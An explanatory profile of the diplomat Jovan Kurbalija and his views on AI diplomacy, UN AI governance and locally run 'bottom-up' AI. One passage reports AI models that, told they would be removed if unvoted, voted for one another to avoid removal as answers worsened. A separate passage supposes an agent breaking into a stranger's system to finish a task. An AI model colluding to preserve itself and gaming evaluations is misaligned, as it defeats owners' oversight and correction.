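# Jovan Kurbalija on AI Diplomacy and Global AI Governance

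## From diplomacy to internet governance: Kurbalija's career and method

Jovan Kurbalija is a former diplomat who has spent more than three decades teaching diplomats about digital technology. He founded and directs DiploFoundation (Diplo), a Swiss-Maltese foundation that trains diplomats and studies digital policy. He also heads the Geneva Internet Platform, a centre where governments, companies and campaigners discuss that policy. His public views on AI concern how states should negotiate over it, who should hold the knowledge that AI systems draw on, and how much weight governments should give to the risk of human extinction. He formed his way of arguing in the disputes of the 1990s and 2000s over who should run the internet, well before AI became a diplomatic subject.

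Kurbalija studied international law and served as a Yugoslav diplomat, according to ICANNWiki's *Jovan Kurbalija*. In 1992, a year before the first widely used web browser appeared, he set up a unit at Malta's Mediterranean Academy of Diplomatic Studies to study how information technology affected diplomacy. From 1997 he oversaw a postgraduate diploma course on the same subject. He also built tools for diplomats, including databases and online courses, according to CircleID's *Jovan Kurbalija*. The unit became DiploFoundation in 2002.

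Two years later he joined the UN's Working Group on Internet Governance, which had to define "internet governance". The group worked for the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN summit held in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. In the foreword to his textbook, *An Introduction to Internet Governance*, Kurbalija recalls that friends who heard about this work asked him to fix their printers. His trouble explaining the work was one reason he began to write and draw teaching material on the subject. From 2006 to 2010, according to Digital Watch's profile *Jovan Kurbalija*, he was special adviser to the chairman of the Internet Governance Forum, the yearly UN meeting that the Tunis summit created.

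### Who should govern the internet

The Tunis summit adopted the working group's definition of internet governance, under which governments, the private sector and civil society, "in their respective roles", develop and apply the shared principles, rules and procedures that shape the internet. The wording left much open. Many delegations had at first taken "governance" to mean government, and Kurbalija notes that translation reinforced this reading, since the Spanish and French equivalents suggested public administration. On that reading, states should settle internet questions among themselves and give everyone else a limited part.

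The rival idea is multistakeholder governance, in which companies, civil society and technical experts take part in policy-making alongside governments. The first Internet Governance Forum, in Athens in 2006, put it into practice. States, businesses, academics, engineers and campaigners participated as equals, and journalists moderated the debates. Critics called it a talk show because it ended without a final document or plan of action. The disagreement deepened in Dubai in 2012, when governments met to revise the international telecommunication rules and failed to reach consensus. Western countries defended the multistakeholder model, while China, Russia and Arab countries leaned towards an intergovernmental one.

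Money and staffing affect this dispute, as well as ideology. Engineers and developed countries mostly favour a decentralised system, with many bodies each handling a part of the internet. A small foreign ministry cannot follow them all. Kurbalija points out that countries with few people and little money struggle to attend meetings even in Geneva and New York, let alone those of the specialised technical bodies. He says this is a main reason some of them want a single international organisation to deal with the whole field. Another remedy is to train their diplomats, which is what Diplo does.

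### What Diplo does and who pays

Diplo teaches mainly online, in groups of up to 30. Each week, participants read a lecture text and comment on it line by line, and the lecturers and other participants reply. The foundation also offers a master's degree in contemporary diplomacy with the University of Malta. In 2024 it offered 30 certificate courses and had more than 7,850 alumni in 208 countries and territories, according to DiploFoundation's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). More than 800 Mexican diplomats have taken its courses since 2004 under an agreement between Mexico, Malta and Switzerland.

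Governments support much of this work. Malta pays for scholarships for students from developing countries and for maintaining the online courses. According to DiploFoundation's *Annual Report 2023* (2024), the German foreign ministry funded a two-day course in New York for 48 participants from 38 countries, and the British foreign ministry, with German support, funded a second one for 38 diplomats from 33 countries. Both courses prepared UN missions for talks such as those on the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. The US mission in Geneva supported a series of technology briefings for diplomats from small and developing countries. The European Union funds a project to bring more civil society groups into internet governance.

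The Geneva Internet Platform is more directly linked to one state, Switzerland. The Swiss foreign ministry and the Swiss Federal Office of Communications initiated it in 2014, and Diplo runs it for them, supplying the experts and the administration. Astruc's *Geneva Internet Platform Launches* (2014) reports that the organisers offered it at the April launch as neutral ground for all sides of the internet debate. According to ITU's *Project Details*, the University of Geneva, a Geneva centre on the governance of security forces and the board of Switzerland's federal institutes of technology also had seats on its steering committee. The platform's *Where Technology Meets Humanity* openly states Switzerland's own aim of strengthening Geneva's role as a digital hub.

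Diplo and the platform publish the Digital Watch observatory from the same offices. This website tracks digital policy and reports on conference sessions, and since 2023 it has done so partly with Diplo's own AI tools. Diplomats can use it to read about meetings they cannot attend. It also carries many of the accounts of Kurbalija's speeches and interviews, so reports of what he said often come from the organisation he directs.

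Kurbalija's advice often coincides with his institution's interests. In his message for 2023, he wrote of an "urgent need for greater governance capacity" in African countries faced with AI, and Diplo provides training in that. Digital Watch's *Kurbalija* summarises his interview with the Geneva broadcaster Léman Bleu, in which he said the city's tradition of thinking about science suits it to digital diplomacy, citing Mary Shelley, Voltaire and Borges, who all had ties to Geneva. That argument also serves the Swiss authorities who started his platform. This overlap doesn't make his advice wrong. Small missions do have few people, and the governments that keep sending their diplomats to Diplo presumably find some use in it. But the many enrolment figures and counts of class comments that Diplo publishes measure how much teaching took place, not whether a trained delegation got more out of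 a negotiation.

### Sorting the field into baskets

Kurbalija's best-known work began as course material. In 1997 he prepared a training course on information technology policy for officials from Commonwealth countries, and to make the subject manageable he divided it into five groups of issues, which he called baskets. By the seventh edition of *An Introduction to Internet Governance*, in 2016, there were seven baskets (infrastructure, security, legal, economic, development, sociocultural and human rights), containing some 40 to 50 issues. He has kept adjusting the scheme in response to his students, who numbered more than 3,000 by the end of 2015. The issues themselves change less than their order of importance. Spam was a leading concern when the UN working group met in 2004 but had faded a decade later, largely because filters improved.

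Network neutrality, the principle that a network should carry all traffic without favouring any of it, shows how the scheme works. Kurbalija puts it in the infrastructure basket, next to the domain name system (the internet's address book) and technical standards, because it concerns how the network handles data. He describes how Google, Yahoo! and Facebook defended neutrality because their businesses depended on it, while telecommunications companies such as Verizon and AT&T wanted to treat some traffic differently. Others value neutrality as a safeguard of free communication, so it could as easily have gone in the human rights basket. Kurbalija wants delegates who start with the technical issue to see these commercial and rights questions too, and he warns repeatedly against dealing with such issues in separate "silos".

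Artificial intelligence fit less well into the classification. The 2016 edition covered it in a short part of the economic basket on emerging trends, along with the Internet of Things and the sharing economy. Yet in the introduction to the same edition, Kurbalija treated AI as a constitutional matter. He took up the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's argument that software code may come to regulate society in place of law, and added that AI would probably transfer some human decisions to machines. The classification did not yet reflect this view of AI. Classifying known issues helps newcomers find their way around a settled field, but it is a poor way to judge how large a new issue will become.

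Diplomats still had good reason to want the map. Before the 2003 Geneva summit, many delegations did not understand what internet governance covered, and Kurbalija says the mapping by academics and the UN working group made later talks more efficient. He has a stake in that claim, but the secretariat of a UN commission used a similar set of seven clusters in a 2014 study of internet policy issues. The book also suits negotiators because Kurbalija mostly avoids telling them what to think. He disclaims any "definite statements" on the issues and lays out the competing positions and who holds them.

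The book spread partly because new editions coincided with diplomatic events. Diplo printed the material as a booklet in 2004. It published a revised version with an Indian partner in 2008, when India hosted the Internet Governance Forum, and another with the Egyptian communications ministry in 2009, when the forum met in Sharm el Sheikh. Later editions were produced with the African, Caribbean and Pacific group of states, the EU and Azerbaijan's diplomatic academy. Diplo gives the text away under a licence that allows non-commercial copying, and encourages translation. According to the title of a session at the 2014 Internet Governance Forum, the book had reached ten thousand copies in ten languages over ten years. That is a modest number of printed books, but a wide reach for a textbook on a specialised branch of diplomacy.

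### The UN panel of 2018–2019

In July 2018 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation to advise on how governments, companies and others could work together on digital technology. Melinda Gates and Alibaba founder Jack Ma chaired it, and the 18 other members included Vinton Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols, and the economist Jean Tirole. Kurbalija and Amandeep Singh Gill of India were the executive directors of the panel's secretariat, and Kurbalija sat with the panel *ex officio*, according to the United Nations' *High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*. He took leave from Diplo and the Geneva Internet Platform for the duration, according to ITIF's *Jovan Kurbalija*. Gill later became the Secretary-General's envoy on technology, and his office co-hosted Diplo's two New York courses in 2023.

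The panel delivered its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, on 10 June 2019. On the machinery for global cooperation the members put forward three models:

- The first, "Internet Governance Forum Plus", would give the existing forum more substance, with new units to develop policy proposals and to answer governments' requests for help.
- A "distributed co-governance architecture" would extend the way engineers already run the internet, through loose networks that draft norms for others to adopt.
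- A "digital commons architecture" would treat parts of the digital world as a shared resource and borrow from the agreements that states have made on other common domains, such as outer space.

The Association for Progressive Communications (APC) pointed out in a commentary that the panel offered three options because it could not agree on one. APC added that states had already failed for fifteen years to agree on what "enhanced cooperation" in internet governance meant, and that world politics had since become more polarised.

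The panel was more definite about AI. It recommended that designers build autonomous systems so that people can explain the systems' decisions and remain accountable for their use. It also called for audits and certification schemes to check compliance with engineering and ethical standards, and held that no one should delegate life-and-death decisions to machines.

These are the panel's conclusions, and Kurbalija's post does not show that he agreed with them. A secretariat organises consultations, prepares drafts and looks for words that 20 people can accept; it may influence a text a good deal without agreeing with all of it. Nine days after publication, he presented the report as head of the secretariat at EuroDIG, a European forum on internet governance. Digital Watch's *Digital cooperation* (2019) describes him explaining the panel's mandate and main findings there. Human accountability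 for machines recurs in what he has since written under his own name, which is better evidence of his opinion. Guterres took up the panel's work in a "roadmap" of June 2020, which supported cooperation on trustworthy AI and a better architecture for digital cooperation.

### Arguing from the history of technology

Kurbalija usually approaches a new technology by first looking for an older one to compare it with. In the textbook he divides opinion on almost every internet issue into an "old-real" and a "new-cyber" camp. The old-real camp sees the internet as one more device after the telegraph, the telephone and the radio, and would apply existing law to it with small changes. The new-cyber camp believes that the internet has separated social life from territory and therefore needs new law. Kurbalija saw the old-real view gaining ground by 2016, and he leans that way himself, advising that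 any initiative start from existing rules because this keeps the law stable and saves work.

Kurbalija knows that comparisons can mislead, and for each common one he notes the similarities, the differences and who finds it useful. Opponents of censorship, for example, liked to compare the internet to the telephone, since nobody regulates what people say on the phone. Others made the same comparison because they wanted national authorities and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency, to govern the internet as they govern telephone numbers. Asking who uses a comparison, and for what purpose, is probably the most useful part of Kurbalija's method, and it applies equally to his own comparisons.

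His favourite among these is the Sumerian poem "Enmerkar and the Lord of Aratta", which is some four thousand years old. He retells it in *Diplomacy and technology*, a podcast from United Nations Library & Archives Geneva. Enmerkar, the king of Uruk, sends a messenger back and forth to a rival ruler. When there are too many messages for the messenger to remember, Enmerkar invents writing and puts his words on a clay tablet. Kurbalija then discusses the Amarna letters of ancient Egypt, which he compares to modern diplomatic notes, the Persian messenger service under Cyrus the Great, Roman and Byzantine methods of concealing information, and finally social media and AI. He finds both continuity and change in this history, and concludes that diplomats should stay open to new technology and use it sensibly.

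The story is doubtful as history, because the earliest Mesopotamian tablets mostly record goods and rations, so writing more likely began with accounting than with royal messages. The poem is better evidence of how Sumerians thought about envoys and their burdens, and it does support Kurbalija's modest point that diplomats have absorbed large changes in their tools before. It is weaker support when the tool is AI, because an AI system can choose the words itself, while a clay tablet only carries the words Enmerkar chose. Kurbalija had seen this difficulty in 2016, when he wrote that society would have to find the line between machines that take over daily tasks and machines that make decisions about its political and legal order.

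## How Kurbalija thinks states should negotiate over AI

Diplo says AI affects diplomacy in three ways, as a topic, a tool and part of the environment. AI was a topic in 2024, when the United States and China each brought a resolution on it to the UN General Assembly. It is a tool when a foreign ministry uses it to sort emails sent to its consulates. It is part of the environment when the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, because access to chips then affects a state's strength in talks on other subjects.

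Kurbalija uses this scheme, but he has no clear claim to have published it first. Pajares Sangay, in a student thesis, traces it to two sources. One is a 2019 paper that Corneliu Bjola, a scholar of digital diplomacy at Oxford, wrote for Spain's Elcano Royal Institute. The other is the work of Katharina Höne and her colleagues at DiploFoundation, who produced *Mapping the challenges and opportunities of artificial intelligence* the same year. In the thesis, the third part is AI as "a geopolitical factor", which is narrower than an environment.

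### What happens to the diplomat's job

Kurbalija expects AI to change diplomats' daily work a great deal, mostly for the better. In a January 2026 webinar, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Predictions* (2026), he called diplomacy a "text-based profession", in which even a chat in a UN corridor ends in a cable to the capital. If software writes the cables, he argues, "bureaucratic diplomacy" will end and diplomats can go back to persuading the other side and finding compromises. He likewise argues in *How to train diplomats for the AI era?* that AI can strengthen the core of diplomacy if diplomats learn new skills.

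Foreign ministries already have much of this software. *AI-Powered Diplomacy*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, lists drafting speeches, analysing video of Security Council debates and detecting early signs of conflict among AI's present uses. The Belfer Center agrees with Kurbalija that AI will probably not replace the human core of diplomacy in the short term. But its list also includes simulating negotiations, so the tools already do more than paperwork.

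In the same webinar, Kurbalija told a story that counts against his own prediction. An international organisation had published a 120-page policy report on AI with its staff's chatbot prompts still in the text. A diplomat in a capital would still have to read it, he said, because page 56 might contain something dangerous for the country. Text that is easy to generate makes more work for readers, and a three-person mission will be affected first. The mission can have AI summarise the report, but it must then trust that the summary covers what matters on page 56. Kurbalija also complained that students who let ChatGPT write their essays no longer develop critical thinking. Young diplomats have traditionally learned to judge a negotiation partly by reporting on it, so the same complaint ought to apply to those who let AI write their reports.

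### Who negotiates, and what they want

Kurbalija's fullest account of AI as a topic of diplomacy is "AI Diplomacy", a chapter in *AI Governance Ethics* (2024), edited by Stückelberger, Merchán Rocamora and colleagues. He builds the chapter around simple questions, beginning with why AI needs diplomacy. He answers that AI crosses borders, so states must cooperate on data, security and economic policy, and that it develops fast, so international rules must be able to adapt. He adds that AI can shift power between states and trigger conflicts.

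The argument from speed is the weakest of these. Fast-changing technology needs fast rules, but diplomacy rarely produces them. Even the EU, whose members share a legislature, took from spring 2021 to June 2024 to agree its AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and regulates others according to their risk. ChatGPT came out halfway through, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the first draft had hardly covered.

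Kurbalija puts governments first among the negotiators. He sees the United States and China as the AI superpowers and the EU as the leading regulator, with Japan and India also active. For companies, he asks what each one stands to gain. Nvidia sells the processors on which AI runs, so it favours countries building their own AI infrastructure. Meta in 2024 gave its models away and defended open-source AI, while OpenAI and others argued that open models were a security risk. Microsoft financed OpenAI but, in his reading, kept some distance in case regulators acted against OpenAI.

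Kurbalija criticizes OpenAI most sharply. The company had called for regulation for years, yet it opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and let the state sue over severe harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Kurbalija advises policymakers to look carefully at this "gap between rhetoric and actions" when they read OpenAI's statements on transparency or democratic oversight. He leaves out OpenAI's answer that the federal government, not individual states, should make such rules. That position is coherent, but it was an easy one for the company to take because Congress was not close to passing a comparable law. Kurbalija also slightly overstates the contrast with OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which he describes as supporting the bill. After the bill was amended, Anthropic concluded that its benefits probably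 outweighed its costs.

### How they negotiate

Much of the chapter lists instruments for governing AI, from company principles to treaties. Seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023, and eight more followed that September. Singapore offers companies guidance and a testing toolkit. China regulates one application at a time, with separate rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with a wider membership than the EU, adopted a convention on AI in 2024 after talks that included the United States, Japan and Mexico.

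Kurbalija mentions the two General Assembly resolutions of 2024 only briefly, but Anna Walch, an Austrian diplomat in Geneva, gives their history in the same volume. The United States proposed the first, on safe and trustworthy AI for development, and human rights were a main point of contention in the talks. Weeks after the Assembly adopted it in March, China announced a second resolution, on capacity building, to balance what it considered too much emphasis on human rights. China's draft did not mention human rights, but other states negotiated references to them into several paragraphs, and the Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus. Everyone could accept both resolutions because neither obliged anyone to do much.

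Negotiators borrow from old institutions when they design new ones, and Kurbalija reviews the usual examples. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews the science and states how likely each effect is. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, pools research. He notes that people who worry mainly about safety tend to choose the IAEA. His textbook raised the same question about the motives behind comparisons for the internet. He spends less time on where the comparisons fail. IAEA inspectors can account for uranium because it is scarce and hard to hide, whereas anyone with a trained model's files can copy them in minutes. The large data centres where companies train models would be easier to inspect.

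### The case for Geneva

Kurbalija lists eight centres of AI diplomacy: the San Francisco Bay Area, Washington, New York, Brussels, Beijing, Geneva, Paris and London. Geneva counts as a centre because it has dealt with new technologies since governments founded the International Telecommunication Union in the nineteenth century. The city hosts three main digital standards bodies, the yearly AI for Good summit and UN agencies that use AI in health and weather forecasting.

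By January 2026 he had narrowed this to three things Geneva could offer. It could train officials through apprenticeships, on the Swiss model, and develop AI standards. Its international organisations could also become places where people check facts. He said visitors used to come to Diplo's website for information, but many now arrive from ChatGPT or Google to verify what they have just read. His evidence comes from one website, but the fact-checking idea is more specific than most talk of "hubs".

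Standards are probably the strongest of the three. Kurbalija compares AI with social media, where users could not easily leave a platform once their contacts and content were on it. Common technical standards would let a ministry move its AI system from OpenAI to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, without starting again. But he acknowledged that Diplo cannot impose standards on the large AI companies, and Geneva's standards bodies can't either, because most of their standards are voluntary.

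Roxana Radu of Oxford, another contributor to the 2024 volume, also sees Geneva's strength in standards and international law. But she finds that most organisations there work in isolation from one another, which makes it hard for the city to have a strong voice. Money is also a problem. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 31 UN bodies and 35 other organisations, according to Digital Watch's *Weekly #244 Looking ahead* (2026). Kurbalija accepts that Geneva will suffer if the multilateral system does.

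### Existing law and the question of data

His last question is what states should negotiate about. His survey covers jobs, the environment, security, human rights and data, and the underlying choice is whether to write new law or use existing law. In his textbook he advised starting from existing rules. In the 2024 chapter he attributes to some governments, including Switzerland, the view that laws on product safety, competition and data protection already apply to AI, whatever technology a company uses, and that legislators who act before they understand the effects may regulate the wrong thing. He does not say there that existing law is enough. He is firmer about enforcing existing laws. In January 2026 he said that Germany's history gives it good reason to restrict Nazi material online, and he asked who the technology companies were to call 80 million Germans backward for it.

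The best objection concerns harms for which nobody is clearly liable. Suppose a company gives an AI agent a harmless task, and the agent breaks into a stranger's computer system to complete it. The user asked for nothing illegal and the developer did not intend the break-in, so criminal law, which usually requires intent, may not apply to either. In a negligence claim, the victim would have to prove what the developer should have done differently, and the developer holds most of the evidence. The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 to ease that burden of proof, then withdrew it in 2025. Existing law can cover AI, but legislators still have to extend some of it, as the EU did when it applied its strict product liability rules to software. Those rules cover software that reaches the market after 8 December 2026, and only individuals can claim under them.

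Kurbalija emphasizes data because AI models learn from it. The public knows little about whose articles, books and personal details went into a given model. Writers, musicians and publishers have sued AI companies since 2023, and some people propose a "learn right", similar to copyright, to govern what a company may use for training. Kurbalija also warns that developers are running out of internet text and turning to synthetic data (data produced by other AI systems), which can make models less accurate and more uniform. He suggests that regulators could begin by pressing companies to disclose their data.

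Disclosing training data would help an author who suspects that a company has copied a book, but it would reveal much less about how a model behaves. A regulator could read the full list of training documents and still not know whether the model can find security holes or will follow a dangerous instruction. Someone has to test the finished system to find out. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Kurbalija describes in the same chapter, required the developers of the most capable models to report their safety tests and how they protected the finished models from theft. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Kurbalija's warning about synthetic data also no longer holds up as a general rule. The decline appears mainly when models train repeatedly on unfiltered AI output without fresh human material, and developers have since improved their models considerably with synthetic data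 that they select and check.

### A divided field

States are negotiating over AI in a world that Kurbalija sees splitting into technological blocs. In January 2026 he expected digital services to fragment around the United States, China and possibly the EU, even though the internet still worked as one network. He saw a weak spot in ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names. It is a California corporation, so American authorities could in theory order it to remove a country's domain. He thought this unlikely because it would also hurt American companies, but no longer unthinkable.

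Besides geopolitics, Kurbalija considered "geo-emotions", or how people in different countries feel about AI. Citing an Ipsos survey, he said that about 38% of Americans were enthusiastic about AI, compared with about 80% of Chinese. The United States has the leading AI companies but one of the most sceptical publics, and he expected this to matter in the November 2026 US elections.

Some governments share his worry about blocs. At the UN's July 2026 meeting in Geneva, Pakistan's minister warned of "2 parallel AI ecosystems" in which most countries would only follow rules set by others, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Bridging AI divides* (2026). China's ambassador said that no one should force countries to take sides when choosing AI products.

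### The new UN bodies

The UN's answer to this division came out of the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. Kurbalija identified three proposals in the Compact negotiations: a scientific panel, a yearly dialogue and a fund for AI in development. The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025.

The Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from more than 2,600 candidates. They serve in a personal capacity for three years from February 2026 and report every year. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, 117 states voted for the appointments and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The United States, which is home to most of the leading AI companies, called the panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

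The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum with no power to make rules. According to Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2025), governments and others meet for up to two days a year, in Geneva or New York, alongside other UN conferences.

A third process, the WSIS+20 review, covered in 2025 the twenty years of work since the World Summit on the Information Society. It also gave UN agencies the job of mapping their AI training and fellowships, looking for gaps and reporting to the Dialogue. According to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, the agencies presented their first results in July 2026. They had counted 623 capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN entities, but only 87 involved more than one entity. A small ministry looking for help faces much the same maze that Kurbalija described for internet policy two decades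 earlier.

Kurbalija judges all these processes by whether diplomats and members of parliament can protect people's digital interests. He said in January that this is what matters, though he could spend hours discussing the World Summit's conclusions. He gave the example of a man in Serbia who had built a business on YouTube until the company removed his channel. YouTube ignored him and his government could not help. Kurbalija said that only the American and Chinese governments could have. That goes too far, because the EU's Digital Services Act gives users in member states a right to challenge such removals, first with the platform and then before an independent dispute body, although Serbia is not in the EU.

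### Many events, little advance?

In the same webinar he forecast that 2026 would bring "many events, discussions" on AI governance, "but ultimately we won't be advancing". He also said that he avoided big AI meetings, where speakers repeat the same points about ethics and bias. Six months later he helped to run such a meeting, co-chairing the Dialogue's session on bridging AI divides with Senegal's minister for communications, before an audience he put at 500. He opened by saying that AI is about "not data, knowledge". After Ethiopia's ambassador had spoken, he closed by describing the Ark of the Covenant, which Ethiopian tradition places at Aksum, as an early codification of human wisdom.

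The first half of the forecast was easy to get right. More than 4,200 people registered for the Dialogue, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports over 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. Before the meeting, the organisers spoke of "tangible outcomes", according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*.

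The main outcome was an 18-page summary released on 8 September by the Dialogue's two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they found convergence: AI holds promise but carries risks, deep divides in computing power and skills persist, human rights and especially children need protection, and nobody can govern AI alone. Few governments would have disputed any of this a year earlier. The co-chairs acknowledged this in their closing speeches, and one said that the gap was no longer in principles but in "practical mechanisms".

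The practical results included a single web page listing UN agencies' AI training and fellowships, and a framework for cooperation drafted by research centres from several regions. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) is more positive about the process than Kurbalija's forecast. The New York University centre points out that the UN, unlike other AI forums, can bring in every country on formally equal terms, although this breadth makes it hard to agree on anything of substance. It expects the next co-chairs to seek common understandings on priority areas at the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told the closing session that AI now develops from quarter to quarter, so governance working "on a yearly basis" was a problem.

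Kurbalija was right about the UN. The Serbian YouTuber has no more recourse after the Dialogue than before it. But as a forecast for AI governance in general, his view did not account for a change that was already scheduled. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. It can demand information, evaluate the models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A public authority can therefore act for its citizens against a foreign AI company, which is what Kurbalija says governance is for. People in Serbia or Senegal benefit only if companies change their products everywhere or if their own governments copy the law, as Brazil and others borrowed from the EU's data protection rules.

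## Human-centred AI and local control of knowledge

Kurbalija calls his human-centred approach to AI "humAInism". He first presented it at the Internet Governance Forum in Berlin in November 2019. Digital Watch's *HumAInism project* (2019) describes a plan in which policymakers would use AI to navigate the growing body of AI regulation, while people would still make the final decisions. Technology companies would also spend about six months feeding as much human knowledge as possible into neural networks, to see what the networks would generate as "a new social contract" for the digital age. Social scientists would then discuss the result. Kurbalija asked his audience to suggest three books to feed into the networks.

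Listeners asked Kurbalija how he would choose the material fairly. He replied that nobody can be completely objective, so the project would be open about its choices. Many cultures pass on what they know by word of mouth, and he planned to find partners who would write it down. Asked what would happen if the machines produced a bad contract, he said the exercise would still show where AI stood, which meant that almost any outcome would count as a success.

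Petru Dumitriu, a Romanian diplomat and senior fellow at Diplo, questioned early on whether a social contract was the right tool. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) and the human condition*, he wanted to ask first what becomes of people who no longer need to learn languages, memorise anything or find their own way. He also expected a divide between a minority who write code and a majority who only use it. The coders have turned out to be less secure than he thought. Kurbalija remarked in January 2026 that programmers were among the first to see AI automate their work.

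In his later talks, Kurbalija uses "social contract" in a more ordinary sense and does not mention the machine-written contract. In January 2026 he described the social contract as a bargain in which citizens pay taxes and do military service and the government protects their interests. He said governments were not keeping their side of it in digital matters.

### The right to be imperfect

By 2023 he had a new slogan, the "right to be humanly imperfect", and he devoted a session to it at that year's Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto. The official captions, *Bottom-up AI and the right to be humanly imperfect* (2023), record his argument that people cannot beat machines at optimisation and should keep some room for laziness, reflection, art and mistakes. He had gone to a Belgrade flea market to look for a new Turing test (a test of whether a machine can pass for a person), because he considered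 the traders both masters of psychology and completely imperfect.

A year later he made the right more specific. In a session at the 2024 forum, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Intelligent machines and society* (2024), he listed rights to remain natural and not be "hacked biologically", to disconnect, to be anonymous, and to be employed in preference to machines. He said the human rights community looked at him as if he came from another planet.

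Parts of this list already have some basis in law. French employees have had a right to disconnect from work since 2017, and data protection law covers some kinds of anonymity. The right to be employed over machines is much vaguer. Kurbalija does not say whether an employer would have to keep a translator whose work software can do for less, or who would pay the difference. When a Brazilian participant in Kyoto asked about people losing their jobs to chatbots, he said he had no answers but that the question belonged at the top of the agenda.

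His reasons also conflict. He defends laziness because Greek philosophers and the British inventors of modern sports had plenty of spare time, and he admits they had it because other people worked for them. If machines did that work, everyone could have spare time, which is an argument for automation. Yet he rejects giving people an income and letting them go fishing, because he thinks work gives them dignity.

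He is more convincing about choice, and the best example is his colleague Sorina Teleanu, Diplo's director of knowledge. In 2024 he urged her to let AI turn her slides on the Global Digital Compact into a book. She wrote the 200-page book herself in 47 days. She could because her employer left the decision to her, a freedom many employees don't have.

### Why run your own AI?

Bottom-up AI is the most practical part of humAInism. Kurbalija begins his case for it by criticising data protection. Data, he said in the January 2026 webinar, is "just ingredients". When an AI service summarises an online meeting, it also captures what the participants noticed, how they reasoned and what they concluded. This is what he calls knowledge, and he regards its concentration in a few companies as a medium-term danger of AI. A company that holds a ministry's knowledge and supplies the system the ministry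 consults before making a decision gains influence over that decision. He concludes that people and institutions should run their own AI systems, which he calls "technically feasible, financially affordable, and ethically desirable".

Kurbalija got the idea for how to do this from Diplo's line-by-line comments on lecture texts, a teaching method some twenty years old. If he and Teleanu annotate an article on the Middle East, their comments record which paragraphs matter and why. Software can then store the connections as a knowledge graph, a map of linked people, topics and arguments. Diplo uses the term "cognitive proximity" for the closeness between people that lets them share know-how they can't easily put into words. In its slides in UNCTAD's *Biases about biases*, Diplo predicts that breakthroughs will come from small, well-annotated data sets of this kind.

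Kurbalija also uses his own writing to question why he would need an enormous model. When he analysed it over Christmas, he found a vocabulary of three to four thousand words and about 30 ways of framing an issue. But a diplomat's assistant also has to understand what other people write, which may include a fisheries treaty in Spanish.

Kurbalija told the 2024 forum that people who use ChatGPT are training it, but this is not always so. Providers commonly promise business customers not to train on their text, and many consumer services let users opt out. Dependence on a provider is a better reason than knowledge capture for a ministry to run a system locally, because even a provider that keeps this promise can raise its prices or withdraw the model.

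A participant named Parminder raised a harder objection at a UN trade conference in December 2023. According to Digital Watch's *Bottom-up AI and the right to be humanly imperfect* (2023), an automatic report of the session, Parminder pointed out that small systems rely on models that others have already trained on huge amounts of data, biases included, and that big systems generally win. Kurbalija answered that growth was a matter of political will, which does not address the reliance on models trained by others. A ministry that downloads a model controls its own documents and questions, but a company such as Meta or DeepSeek has already shaped how the model responds.

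Diplo is an example of how hard independence is. In December 2024 Kurbalija said that everything it used was open source, including the language models. In January 2026, in a warning about security, he counted close to 500 connections between Diplo and outside tools and called them a "huge vulnerability". He did not say how many of them led to closed models.

One clear benefit of local control is that owners can see what their system is doing and change it. *AI as commons* gives the example of the YouTuber PewDiePie, who ran several AI models that voted on the best answer. He removed any model that consistently failed to get votes, and told the models about this rule. They then began voting for one another, which protected them from removal, even when the answers got worse. He noticed this and replaced them with simpler models, and the strategic voting stopped. A customer of a closed service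 would have had to wait for the provider to make that change.

### "Techno-slavery" and the freedom to leave

In the January webinar, the moderator asked Kurbalija about "techno-feudalism", a term for the power of digital platforms that the Greek economist Yanis Varoufakis popularised. Kurbalija said he feared something worse, "techno-slavery". He argued that peasants under feudalism had some agency, while slaves have no right to choose, and that people who pass all their knowledge to big systems could end up in the position of slaves. A month later, Varoufakis (2026) used a similar phrase in the title of *Can we escape AI slavery?*. In the subtitle, he calls the political left the only force able to tame the technology companies, whereas Kurbalija puts more faith in local systems and technical standards.

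Kurbalija said he did not want to be alarmist, but his comparison to slavery is alarmist. In the same answer he mentioned some 60 million people living in actual slavery (the International Labour Organization's estimate for 2021 was just under 50 million), who are not free to leave. His remedy, interoperable standards, addresses the milder problem of customers who are free to leave a platform but would lose too much by leaving.

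Kurbalija mentions data, knowledge graphs and weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training, as things a ministry might take along when it changes its AI provider. Switching to another model is already fairly easy, because many providers accept requests in the same format. The ministry can also move its documents and annotations if it keeps them in ordinary files. It generally can't move adjusted weights, because they work only in the model they were made for. A ministry that follows Kurbalija's advice should therefore keep its knowledge outside the model as far as possible.

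### Small states and small languages

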